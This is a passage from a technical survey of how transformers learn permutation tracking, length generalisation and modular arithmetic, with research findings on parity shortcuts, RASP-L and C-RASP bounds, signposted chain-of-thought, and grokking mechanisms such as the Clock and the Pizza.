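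Attention patterns supported the division. The researchers scored each attention head by the share of list lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. The two highest scores were 90% and 86% in a parity-associative model trained on S₃, and 84% and 81% in one trained on S₅. No head scored above 6% in the associative models they scored. At about the second layer of the parity-associative models for S₃, the probe gave the correct arrangement a probability of one third, which is the expected value if only the parity can be determined at that layer.

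No model showed either the sequential or the fully parallel signature. This is a little surprising for S₃, which has an exact fixed-depth solution that the models did not appear to use.

Li and colleagues caution that the signatures are "necessary, but not sufficient" for the algorithms. A model that uses the associative algorithm must show the associative signature, but a model with that signature may compute the answer in some messier way that produces the same pattern. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against the two algorithms with no matching models than for the two with matches. (Internal methods have wider limits too.)

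### Errors on longer lists

The two types of model also make different errors. Li and colleagues found that accuracy was close to perfect up to some length and then dropped steeply. They call the length at which it falls below 98% the cutoff. In the associative models, the cutoff was the same for parity and for the full arrangement. In the parity-associative models, the cutoff for parity was longer, so at some lengths the model often gave the wrong arrangement but usually one with the right parity.

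The associative models generally did better on long lists. They also learned faster and reached a lower loss. The parity-associative models first learned the parity over all 100 positions and then the arrangements, starting with short lists. This difference appears early, so the researchers could classify later models from their errors alone after 10,000 training steps.

Associative and parity-associative models can perform equally well on short lists. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 permutations of each list, then on the first 25, 50 and finally 100. After the second stage, all five were perfect on lists of 25. The two that turned out to be associative also generalized to lists of 50, but the three that became parity-associative did not.

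Zhang and Li measured how often a model gets the full arrangement right when it can track only the parity. They trained small four-layer transformers from scratch and looked at positions 17 to 100, beyond the point where the models could track the full arrangement. Among answers with the right parity, 33.3% were fully correct on S₃ and about 1.65% on S₅, almost exactly one in three and one in 60. S₃ has three arrangements of each parity and S₅ has 60, so the models had narrowed the answer down to one parity and were picking at random among its arrangements.

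More training did not necessarily help. After five million updates, one of their models, trained on permutations of four objects, could track the full arrangement for only nine positions. Over positions 17 to 100, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time, but in only 8.28% of those cases did it pick the correct arrangement from the 12 with that parity.

Models can also use shortcuts other than parity. The 12 even permutations of four objects all have the same parity, so parity cannot distinguish them. However, they fall into three classes of four, and a model can identify the class without knowing the order of the inputs. A transformer that Zhang and Li trained on these permutations found the right class 99.96% of the time and the exact permutation 24.98% of the time.

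The associative mechanism also has limits. Even the better models of Li and colleagues broke down beyond roughly the lengths they were trained on. Experiments in Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, suggest that this may be partly because networks learn a separate solution for each length, and so have none for a new length. Transformers trained on modular addition and on S₅ shared little of what they learned between lists of different lengths, and training on several lengths together was sometimes harmful.

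### What decides between the mechanisms

In Li and colleagues' experiments, model size made little difference to whether a model became associative or parity-associative. Architecture and starting weights mattered more. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two types, whether or not they were pretrained. Pretrained Pythia models tended to become associative, while those trained from scratch tended to become parity-associative. In some cases, changing only the order of the training data changed the outcome.

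Training on another task first could determine whether a model became associative. In one version, the researchers first trained models from scratch to predict the next token in artificial documents whose only words were the six permutations of S₃. Each document mixed four "topics" that favoured different permutations. These models always became associative on the real task. A second set of topics had the same effect, but documents of uniformly random permutations did not, so the statistical structure of the documents seems to matter.

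To steer models toward becoming parity-associative, the researchers first trained them to report only the parity of the result. GPT-2 and Pythia models trained from scratch then became parity-associative, as did pretrained Pythia models, which would normally have become associative. Adding a loss term that rewarded representing parity in an early layer also consistently produced parity-associative models.

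Belinda Li, the first author, suggests in MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025) that models that adopt a heuristic early in training start to build it into their mechanisms. The parity experiments fit this well. Parity correctly rules out half the possible answers, so a network gains from learning it before it can do anything else. But this does not explain why the rest of the computation then generalises less well.

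How often each mechanism appears depends heavily on the training set-up. Zhang and Li repeated the S₃ experiment with Pythia-160M, using fresh lists throughout instead of repeating a fixed set. The one pretrained model became associative, as expected, but so did two of the three trained from scratch. But they found no associative models when they trained much smaller models on S₅, using 36 pairs of starting weights and data orders, each at depths of 4, 8 and 12 layers. Each run either learned parity first or made no progress.

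### Tracking objects described in words

Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use these mechanisms for situations described in ordinary language, and two later studies suggest that they often don't. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions to put, remove or move objects, and then asked what one box contained. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last word before the answer predicted whether an object was in that box with an accuracy near 90%, but probes for which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 30%. The model did not seem to keep track of all the boxes as it processed the text.

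Earlier contents of the box also did not appear in earlier layers, as they would have if the model had worked through the changes layer by layer. The model seemed to gather the relevant objects in parallel once the question was clear. Tang and colleagues suspect that the results differ from those of the permutation experiments because the instructions in their task name the objects, so a model can look them up directly.

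Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied the same kind of puzzle with instructions to swap the contents of two boxes. In four Gemma and Llama models, patching indicated that the original contents stay associated with their original boxes. When a question is about a swapped box, attention heads redirect the lookup to the box it exchanged contents with. In the 9-billion-weight Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

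Looking up objects at the end has its own weaknesses. When an instruction removed an object from a box, the models that Tang and colleagues studied gave the object a tag, which suppressed it as an answer in general, not only for that box. The researchers predicted from this that the models would make errors that existing tests had missed, and the models did make those errors.

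## When a rule learned on short strings holds on long ones

Transformers that learn parity or permutations usually fail on strings much longer than those in training. On some other tasks they stay accurate at more than ten times the training length. Researchers call this ability length generalisation and have tried to predict which rules allow it.

### The Chomsky hierarchy experiments

One early idea was to rank tasks by the memory they need. The Chomsky hierarchy, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1956, ranks languages this way. A regular language needs only a finite automaton. A context-free language, such as brackets nested to any depth, also needs a stack, a memory in which the machine can read only the top entry. A context-sensitive language needs a tape on which the machine can reach every entry.

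Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested whether this ranking predicts length generalisation. They trained 20,910 networks across 15 tasks on strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. They compared transformers, LSTMs, simple recurrent networks (RNNs) and RNNs with an added stack or tape. The table gives the percentage of correct output symbols for the best of ten random seeds. Guessing would score 20% on bucket sort and 50% on the other tasks.

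| Task | Level | RNN | LSTM | RNN with stack | RNN with tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Are the first and last symbols equal? | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.4 |
| Reverse a string | Context-free | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Duplicate a string | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Bucket sort | Context-sensitive | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

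The RNNs mostly followed the Chomsky hierarchy, as they needed a stack to reverse a string and a tape to duplicate one. Transformers did not, since they failed on parity, which needs only two states, but passed the 90% threshold for success on sorting, which is much higher in the hierarchy.

Delétang and colleagues suspected that the transformers failed because of unfamiliar positions. In a transformer trained to reverse strings, the first-layer activations at length 50 resembled those at length 40, while those at length 150 looked completely different. But they tried five position schemes, including one that left out position information, and even the best scored only 52% on parity. Other causes must therefore contribute, as Liu and colleagues also found. The experiments show only that this training procedure did not find suitable weights, which may still exist.

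### Short programs in RASP-L

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure of difficulty designed for transformers in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* The measure builds on RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A RASP program has no loops. Each line either changes every position separately or gathers information from other positions, as attention does. Their restricted version, RASP-L, allows only small whole numbers. It can compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of a string.

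They conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise in length under three conditions:

1. A single transformer can represent the rule at all lengths.
2. The rule has a short RASP-L program.
3. The training data are diverse enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails elsewhere.

A program that violates the third condition is a shortcut, like the counting rule in the bracket experiments of Li and colleagues.

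Four of the tasks in the experiments had short programs: counting from one number to another, sorting, finding the most common symbol, and copying a string without repeated symbols. Transformers generalised well on all four. Those trained to count through sequences of up to 50 numbers were nearly perfect at 100. But transformers did not generalise at all when the training sequences were all the same length.

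Zhou and colleagues could not write a simple program for parity, ordinary addition or copying a string with repeated symbols. Copying is simpler when no symbol repeats, because the network can search the original string for the symbol it has just written and output the next one. When symbols repeat, there are several matches, and choosing the right one requires arithmetic with positions. For addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance on strings five or more symbols longer than those in training.

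The conjecture also predicted which changes to a task would help. Carrying in addition runs from the last digit to the first, so writing the digits in reverse order makes the program shorter. Zhou and colleagues also labelled the digits so that the network could match them up. With both changes, most networks trained on more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers with the longest possible chains of carries. With the digits in normal order, they could do this only when the training data included carry chains of all lengths in equal proportions.

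In another test, strings of 20 bits were labelled 1 only if every bit was 1, and the last five bits were always 1 in training. A rule that ignored those five bits would also have fitted the training data. The trained transformer still gave the right answer on every test string, including those with a 0 among the last five bits. The researchers explain that searching the whole string for a 0 takes a single line of RASP-L, while ignoring five positions would take extra code. A transformer can therefore learn the intended rule because it is the simpler one, even when the training data also fit another rule.

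The conjecture is about how networks behave, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the weights resemble a compiled program. One practical weakness is that a trainer generally can't check the third condition in advance, because finding the shortest program that fits a data set is probably intractable.

### Counting programs and parity

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved part of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They used C-RASP, a programming language whose programs can count the positions so far at which a condition holds, add and subtract such counts, compare the result with a fixed number, and combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Their theorem concerns an idealised learner that chooses, from a restricted class, a simple transformer that fits all strings up to some length. If the rule can be written as a C-RASP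 program, the chosen transformer generalises to longer strings once that length is large enough.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives a program for brackets nested at most four deep.

1. Let D be the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets.
2. Call a position valid if D is between 0 and 4.
3. Count the invalid positions so far.
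4. Accept the string if, at the last position, that count is 0 and D is 0.

The table applies it to "())(()", an unbalanced string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| D | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Invalid positions so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

D ends at 0, but the count of invalid positions is 1, so the program rejects the string. The same four lines work on strings of any length. Without the upper limit of 4, they check brackets nested to any depth.

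Parity has no such program, and strings consisting only of 1s are enough to prove it. On these strings, the condition "this symbol is a 1" holds at every position. A count of such a condition grows by one at each step. Sums and differences of counts like this either stay constant or move steadily in one direction, so comparing them with a fixed number gives an answer that eventually stops changing. Counting the positions where that answer holds gives another number that eventually stays constant or grows by one at each step, so the argument repeats for every later line. The program's final answer must therefore settle on one value for all sufficiently long strings of 1s, but the correct answer changes with every 1. (Huang and colleagues also allow conditions that repeat with a fixed period. Spacing the 1s one period apart leads to the same contradiction.)

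Experimental results mostly fit this division. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports that transformers reliably generalised on regular languages in C-RASP and consistently failed on those outside it. Its results are averages over the five best seeds for each language, chosen from those that reached 100% in-distribution accuracy, so they do not show how often an ordinary run succeeds.

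Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) ran a harder test in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*. They trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. In one task, the strings are made from two symbols, and the answer depends only on the first symbol in the string. C-RASP can express this rule because it can count the positions so far, and that count is 1 only at the first position. Transformers with ALiBi, a scheme that reduces attention to distant positions, averaged only 56%. Those with a randomised version of RoPE, which encodes positions as rotations, averaged 89%. These results do not contradict the theorem, which covers neither scheme, but they show that having a short program for a rule does not ensure that every kind of transformer will generalise to longer strings.

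On parity, both kinds of transformer scored 49.9%. A network that repeatedly merged neighbouring pairs, using the same weights each time, scored 100%. Its number of merging steps grows with the logarithm of the string's length. Parallel computation can therefore generalise on parity if its depth can grow.

### How long the training strings must be

The theorem of Huang and colleagues guarantees that some training length is sufficient but does not specify it. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, found the first numerical bounds. For a restricted class of one-layer transformers, they prove that a training length proportional to

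max{2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε²}

is enough. Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ the smallest gap between different attention scores, and L a measure of the size of the weights. Position vectors repeat after Δ positions, relative position affects attention only over a distance of τ, |Σ| is the number of symbols, and ε is the permitted error. With 8 bits and a gap of 0.5, the first term is already 65,536. The proof constructs, for any long string, a short one with nearly the same proportions of the symbols that receive attention. Two transformers that nearly agree on the short string must then nearly agree on the long one.

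Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of a C-RASP program with two or more layers. If one could, we could test whether any two such programs always agree by running both on every string up to that length. But a two-layer program can use counts to encode an equation such as x·y = z, and combinations of these encode any polynomial equation. The same test would therefore decide whether such an equation has a solution in whole numbers, which is Hilbert's tenth problem and which no algorithm can solve in general.

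Fixed precision, which restricts every activation to finitely many values, makes a bound possible for transformers without position information. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves that if two such transformers give the same output on all strings up to a length C, they give the same output on all strings. C depends on the number of layers and other dimensions of the two models, so the result requires a limit on the size of the models considered.

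The proof uses an automaton that reads a string and records whether the two transformers have disagreed yet. When the transformers have fixed precision and no position information, the automaton can stay in a state but can never return to one it has left. If a string leads to a disagreement, deleting every symbol that left the state unchanged gives a string that leads to the same disagreement. This string can be no longer than the longest chain of different states, whose length is at most C.

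C can be enormous. Henry and colleagues give two formulas for it and take the smaller result. One contains the number of possible activation values raised to the power of one plus the dimension of an attention head. With 16-bit numbers and a dimension of 64, that factor alone is about 10³¹³. The other formula is the binomial coefficient (rL + |Σ| choose |Σ|), where L is now the number of layers and r depends on the precision. If rL is 100, this formula gives 5,151 for an alphabet of two symbols and about 47 trillion for ten. Yang and colleagues show that the sufficient length grows exponentially with model size in the worst case, and that no better general bound exists for fixed precision.

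The guarantee also holds only if these transformers can represent the intended rule. They cannot represent parity, because its automaton keeps returning to the same two states. For the same reason, they cannot represent the bracket program, where D can return to an earlier value. A transformer may match such a rule on every training string and still fail on longer ones without contradicting the theorem.

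### Why a few long strings can be worth more than many short ones

One task Henry and colleagues used is to report whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared. No string of 14 letters can contain all 15, so strings that short never test the case where all have appeared. A random string needs about 50 letters on average to include all 15, so most strings of length 20 don't test it either.

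The general result follows from the automaton that tracks disagreements. For random strings over s symbols, each new symbol has a probability of at least 1/s of moving the automaton to a new state, unless it has reached a final one. Let a(K) be the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with probability 1/s. At least that share of strings of length K will have reached a final state. If the transformer fits N random training strings of length up to K, its error rate on longer random strings is, with high probability, at most

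ρB / (N · a(K)),

where ρ = s/(s − 1) and B depends on the size of the models and the desired confidence. The table shows the effect for two symbols and C = 20. The last column compares the number of strings needed with the number needed when the strings are very long.

| Maximum training length K | a(K) | Relative number of strings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 4.9% | 20 |
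| 40 | 56% | 1.8 |
| 60 | 99.7% | 1.0 |

Increasing string length from 20 to 30 reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of more than 50,000. Beyond length 40, making strings longer helps little, and adding more strings is more effective. Below length 20, the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of strings.

### What the theorems leave to gradient descent

None of these theorems describes gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains real networks. Henry and colleagues analyse two idealised learners. One returns any transformer that fits the training data, and the other draws random weights until the resulting transformer fits. Yang and colleagues assume a learner that sees every string up to the training length and fits them all perfectly. In practice, training may not find a perfect fit.

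The negative results have limits too, because the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean a network will fail on a particular task. The worst-case bounds give the length at which the data rule out every wrong program of a given size. Gradient descent may find the right program at much shorter lengths, as it did in the test with 20 bits.

Henry and colleagues tested their predictions with ordinary training, using ten seeds and keeping only runs that fitted the training data perfectly. Networks trained on longer strings needed far fewer examples to handle strings five times the training length. More complex rules required longer training strings and more of them, while network size made relatively little difference. The pattern matched the theory, but the constants in the bounds are too large to predict actual numbers.

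### Variation between runs

Even when a task has a suitable program, some training runs find a solution that generalises and others do not. Zhou and colleagues trained 20 networks at each training length on a written-out version of parity. When the training strings had up to 30 symbols, only some of the networks were perfect at length 50, but when they had up to 40, all 20 were. Longer training strings made success more reliable and extended how far the networks could generalise.

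Pert and colleagues report similar variation. On brackets nested up to 12 deep, transformers with ALiBi averaged 84.4% across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points. Choosing the best seed, as Delétang and colleagues did, is a sensible way to test whether an architecture can learn a rule, but it overestimates what a single training run is likely to achieve.

### Chain-of-thought and longer problems

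In chain-of-thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. A transformer with suitably chosen weights can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any algorithm, if it writes enough steps. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, asked whether a transformer can also learn such steps from short examples and produce them correctly on longer ones.

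With a fixed alphabet and standard position schemes, the idealised learner provably can't generalise to arbitrary lengths on many problems, even when it writes out intermediate steps. If a C-RASP program can produce those steps, the problem belongs to the fixed-depth circuit class TC⁰, however many steps the program writes. This is because the program depends on the input only through a fixed number of counts, and the number of possible combinations of counts grows only polynomially with input length. A TC⁰ circuit can compute the counts and look up the answer for that combination. The learner therefore can't generalise to arbitrary lengths on problems outside TC⁰, which probably include tracking permutations of five objects.

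This does not rule out the scratchpad of Liu and colleagues, which puts each state beside the symbol that produces the next state, so the network only needs to look at nearby tokens. Kraus and colleagues instead consider models that receive the whole input first and must then find the right part at each step.

Parity is in TC⁰, so a fixed alphabet is enough if the steps have a suitable format. Kraus and colleagues write "even" at the start and add an entry only when the parity changes, so 1101 gives even, odd, even, odd. The program alternates until it has written one more entry than there are 1s in the input, which C-RASP can check because it can compare two counts. The more obvious format, which writes the current parity after every bit, requires finding the next bit each time.

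For harder problems, Kraus and colleagues let the alphabet grow with the input and give each position its own label, called a signpost. The model can then refer to any position by copying its label. It also records each change as an old value and a new one, so it can find the current value by counting instead of searching for the latest entry. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the record shows 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. The value 1 was written twice and replaced once, which gives a count of 1. The value 0 was there at the start, was written once and was replaced twice, which gives a count of 0. The cell therefore contains 1. They prove that with signposts and this way of recording changes, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine, in a number of written steps proportional to the machine's running time plus the length of the input. A real model has a fixed vocabulary, but it also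 has a limited context window, so a finite set of labels can be enough.

They then trained transformers with 25 million weights on problems of up to length 30. On parity, models that recorded only the changes generalised up to length 60, while those using the obvious format failed. On permutations of five objects, signposts worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes helped further. These figures come from the best three runs in each case. The permutation task was sensitive to the random seed, and when the training length was 50, only one run generalised.

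Kraus and colleagues tested three language models, of 7, 24 and 70 billion weights, using ordinary numbers in the prompts as signposts. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and problem lengths ranged from 10 to 30. Signposts generally improved accuracy on permutations and on evaluating logical formulas, especially for longer problems. Without them, the models sometimes did worse than random guessing because they failed to follow the instructions.

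In the logical formulas, the signposts also showed which parts to evaluate first, so some of the improvement may come from having less to work out. In another test, the models read a list of variable assignments and gave only the final values. All three did much better when comments in the code recorded each change, such as "1 -> 0". These prompting results show that format affects how well pretrained models perform, but they do not test generalisation beyond a known training length, because nobody controlled which problems were in the training data.

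## Grokking: how a memorised table gives way to a rule

In the length experiments, networks had to apply a rule to strings longer than any in training. The arithmetic tasks in grokking research have a finite set of possible inputs. The network trains on some entries of a table, such as the sums of pairs of numbers modulo 97, and has to predict the rest. When a network groks, it predicts the other entries correctly only long after it has memorised the training entries.

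### The original finding and a standard set-up

Power and colleagues trained small transformers on a dozen such tables, including addition and division modulo 97 and the composition of permutations of five objects. Each number or permutation was a separate symbol with no internal structure, so a network could learn that 5 comes after 4 only from the equations.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On the permutation table, the networks took between 1,000 and 10,000 steps to fit the training equations, whatever the size of the training set. But when that set contained about 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points multiplies the time by five to eight. Grokking appears mostly when the training set is barely large enough for the network to generalise. With much larger sets, accuracy on the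 training and held-out equations rose more or less together.

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, give a typical example for addition modulo 97. They trained on 1,882 of the 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs and tested on the other 7,527. A feedforward network with two hidden layers fitted all the training pairs within 1,000 steps. Its test accuracy stayed near 20% for thousands of steps, then rose sharply and passed 99% at step 33,000.

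Even the 20% probably comes from memorisation. This network first adds the embeddings of the two numbers (the lists of values that represent them), so it cannot distinguish 3 + 8 from 8 + 3. About a fifth of the test pairs appear in the training set in reverse order, and a network that has memorised the training set will also get those right.

The degenerate solution here is a lookup table of the training pairs. An ordinary test on held-out pairs detects it, because a network that has only memorised must guess, and a guess is right only about one time in 97. Once a network answers every pair correctly, there are no other inputs on which it could fail. Grokking on these tasks is therefore generalisation within the training distribution.

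### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one network had learned by the time it generalised. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113. The network places the numbers around circles and adds them by adding angles, much as an hour hand at ten reaches one after three hours.

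1. The embedding places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/P and P is the modulus. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle.
2. The attention and feedforward parts add the angles of a and b by multiplying stored values, using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the corresponding formula for the sine.
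3. For each candidate answer c, the output layer computes the score cos(w_k(a + b − c)). The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other candidate.
4. The output layer adds the scores from all the circles, and the candidate with the highest total becomes the answer.

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 360/7 ≈ 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, or 102.9° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2. At frequency 2, each step is twice as large, so 5 is at 154.3° and 4 is at 51.4°. Their sum, 205.7°, is again the position of 2. The table gives the score of each candidate at three frequencies.

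| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each frequency gives 0.62 to two wrong answers, but the pair is different for each frequency, so only the correct answer has a high total.

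Using several frequencies matters more when the modulus is large. Modulo 113, a single frequency gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

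Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation and found that a weighted sum of these cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, but removing everything except those frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of what the network was computing slightly hurt its performance.

### The stages of training

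Nanda and colleagues then looked for the same frequencies at earlier points in training and found three stages. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

- **Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400).** The network fits the training pairs without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** The network gradually comes to rely on the rotation method for the training pairs. Training loss and test loss both stay flat.
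- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** Weight decay removes the memorised answers, and test loss drops suddenly.

So the sudden improvement comes after the rule has formed. Until that improvement, the memorised part of the network contributes to the output on every pair and outweighs the rule on new ones.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains where the frequencies come from, using a simpler network with 512 neurons and no attention, trained on addition modulo 23. At the start of training, each neuron's random weights contain a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. A frequency grows faster if it starts out larger and if its waves in the neuron's input and output weights are better aligned. In a process the researchers compare to a lottery, one frequency eventually dominates each neuron, and the neuron's random starting weights largely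 determine which one.

Each neuron's output combines a signal for the right answer with other terms that depend on how its wave is shifted. When many neurons cover all the frequencies and a wide range of shifts, most of these terms cancel. He, Wang and colleagues prove that some always remain in an idealised version of the network. With inputs x and y, the network also raises the scores of 2x and 2y, by half as much as it raises the score of the correct answer. For 5 + 4, the scores peak at 9, with smaller peaks at 10 and 8.

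In the grokking experiment, the network trained on 75% of the table with weight decay. It first memorised pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, while its accuracy on the other training pairs fell to zero. It learned those pairs only afterwards. Generalisation then followed in two stages. In the first, each neuron's dominant frequency kept growing while weight decay removed the other frequencies, and test loss fell sharply. In the second, from about step 10,000, weight decay became the main influence and slowly brought test accuracy close to perfect.

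The two accounts differ on what happens during memorisation. Nanda and colleagues found that the final frequencies played no part in it. He, Wang and colleagues found that many frequencies were already growing in each neuron, and they describe the memorised solution as a perturbed version of the final one. Both accounts may be correct, since the networks and training sets were different. In the second case, the network starts with something closer to a noisy version of the rule that happens to fit the training pairs, and does not build the rule beside a separate lookup table.

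### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some added on a circle by a method other than rotation. They call the rotation method the Clock and the other the Pizza.

A Pizza network averages the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. The table shows how this works on a twelve-hour dial with a radius of 1.

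| Numbers | Sum modulo 12 | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 2 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 0 and 4 | 4 | 2 o'clock | 0.50 |
| 6 and 10 | 4 | 8 o'clock | 0.50 |
| 5 and 11 | 4 | None | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | None | 0 |

On a clock face, the midpoint of any two numbers that add up to 4 lies on the line from 2 o'clock to 8 o'clock. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. Opposite numbers cause a problem because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The network cannot distinguish 5 + 11, which makes 4, from 2 + 8, which makes 10, using the midpoint alone.

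The difference also appears in the scores. The Clock gives candidate c the score cos(w_k(a + b − c)), and the Pizza gives it

|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

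Both kinds of network were 100% accurate when intact. Zhong and colleagues exposed the difference by keeping only some of the circles and deleting the rest. With one circle left, a Pizza network was right on 32.8% of pairs and failed completely at certain distances between the two numbers. With three circles, it was right on 91.4%, while a Clock network was still 100% accurate.

The architecture influenced which method a network learned. The Clock needs multiplication, which attention can provide, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which a feedforward network can compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues replaced attention with a fixed average, networks tended to learn the Pizza. As they gradually restored attention, the learned method changed abruptly to the Clock, and wider networks needed more attention before this change. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer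 transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers placed the numbers on circles. The others arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those solutions to be analysed later.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron responds to a group of candidate answers that are close together on its circle, and the correct answer is the one shared by the active neurons' groups. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with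 one to four layers, with and without attention.

The number of algorithms therefore depends on the level of detail. Clock and Pizza networks may share a general strategy, but when damaged, only the Pizza network fails on nearly opposite numbers. This difference does not show up in accuracy on the full table.

### Whether grokking means learning the intended rule

A network that learns addition modulo 97 has nothing new to apply its rule to. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a task in which facts can be added later. The model learns single facts, such as who Barack's wife is and when Michelle was born, and must then combine two of them to answer when Barack's wife was born. Michelle is the "bridge" between the two facts.

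The artificial data set had 2,000 entities and 40,000 single facts. The model saw every fact during training, but 5% of them (2,000 facts) never appeared in a combined question. It was then tested on combined questions about those facts. The model was a transformer that uses the same weights in every layer, because ordinary transformers struggle to combine separately learned facts without writing out intermediate steps. To follow its reasoning, the researchers translated the activations at each layer into the entity they most resembled and checked whether the bridge entity appeared.

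The model fitted the training questions after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to recover the right bridge for the test questions. It did not reliably use the bridge to find the answer until about a million steps.

He, Zhang and colleagues next trained a model on additional questions that combined each of the 2,000 facts with an ordinary one, in both the first and the second position. It reached the same result within 300,000 steps, without a long delay, and every correct answer to the test questions went through the bridge. When they later taught both models new facts, the two did equally well. The researchers conclude that the model has already developed the path for facts it has seen in combined questions, and that the long delay is the time it takes to connect the remaining facts to that path. On this account, grokking does not produce a new way of reasoning.

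In a third version, the extra questions used the 2,000 facts only in the second position. The accuracy curve still looked like grokking, but the model no longer reached the correct answers by recovering a bridge. The researchers call this "fake grokking". So a late jump in accuracy is not enough to show that a model has learned the intended procedure.

The most demanding test was to teach the models 2,000 new facts and then ask combined questions about them. If the new fact came first, a grokked model could often recover the bridge and complete the second step immediately. If the new fact came second, the model found the right bridge but could not give the answer without another long period of training or many more examples. The "fake grokked" model memorised the new facts but did not learn to combine them with old ones.

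A person who understands the question can use a new fact in either position, so this model had learned something narrower than the general rule. However, the evidence comes from an unusual architecture and artificial facts, and He, Zhang and colleagues tried only a few ways of adding questions. The fact that the bridge can be read from the activations also does not prove that the model uses it.

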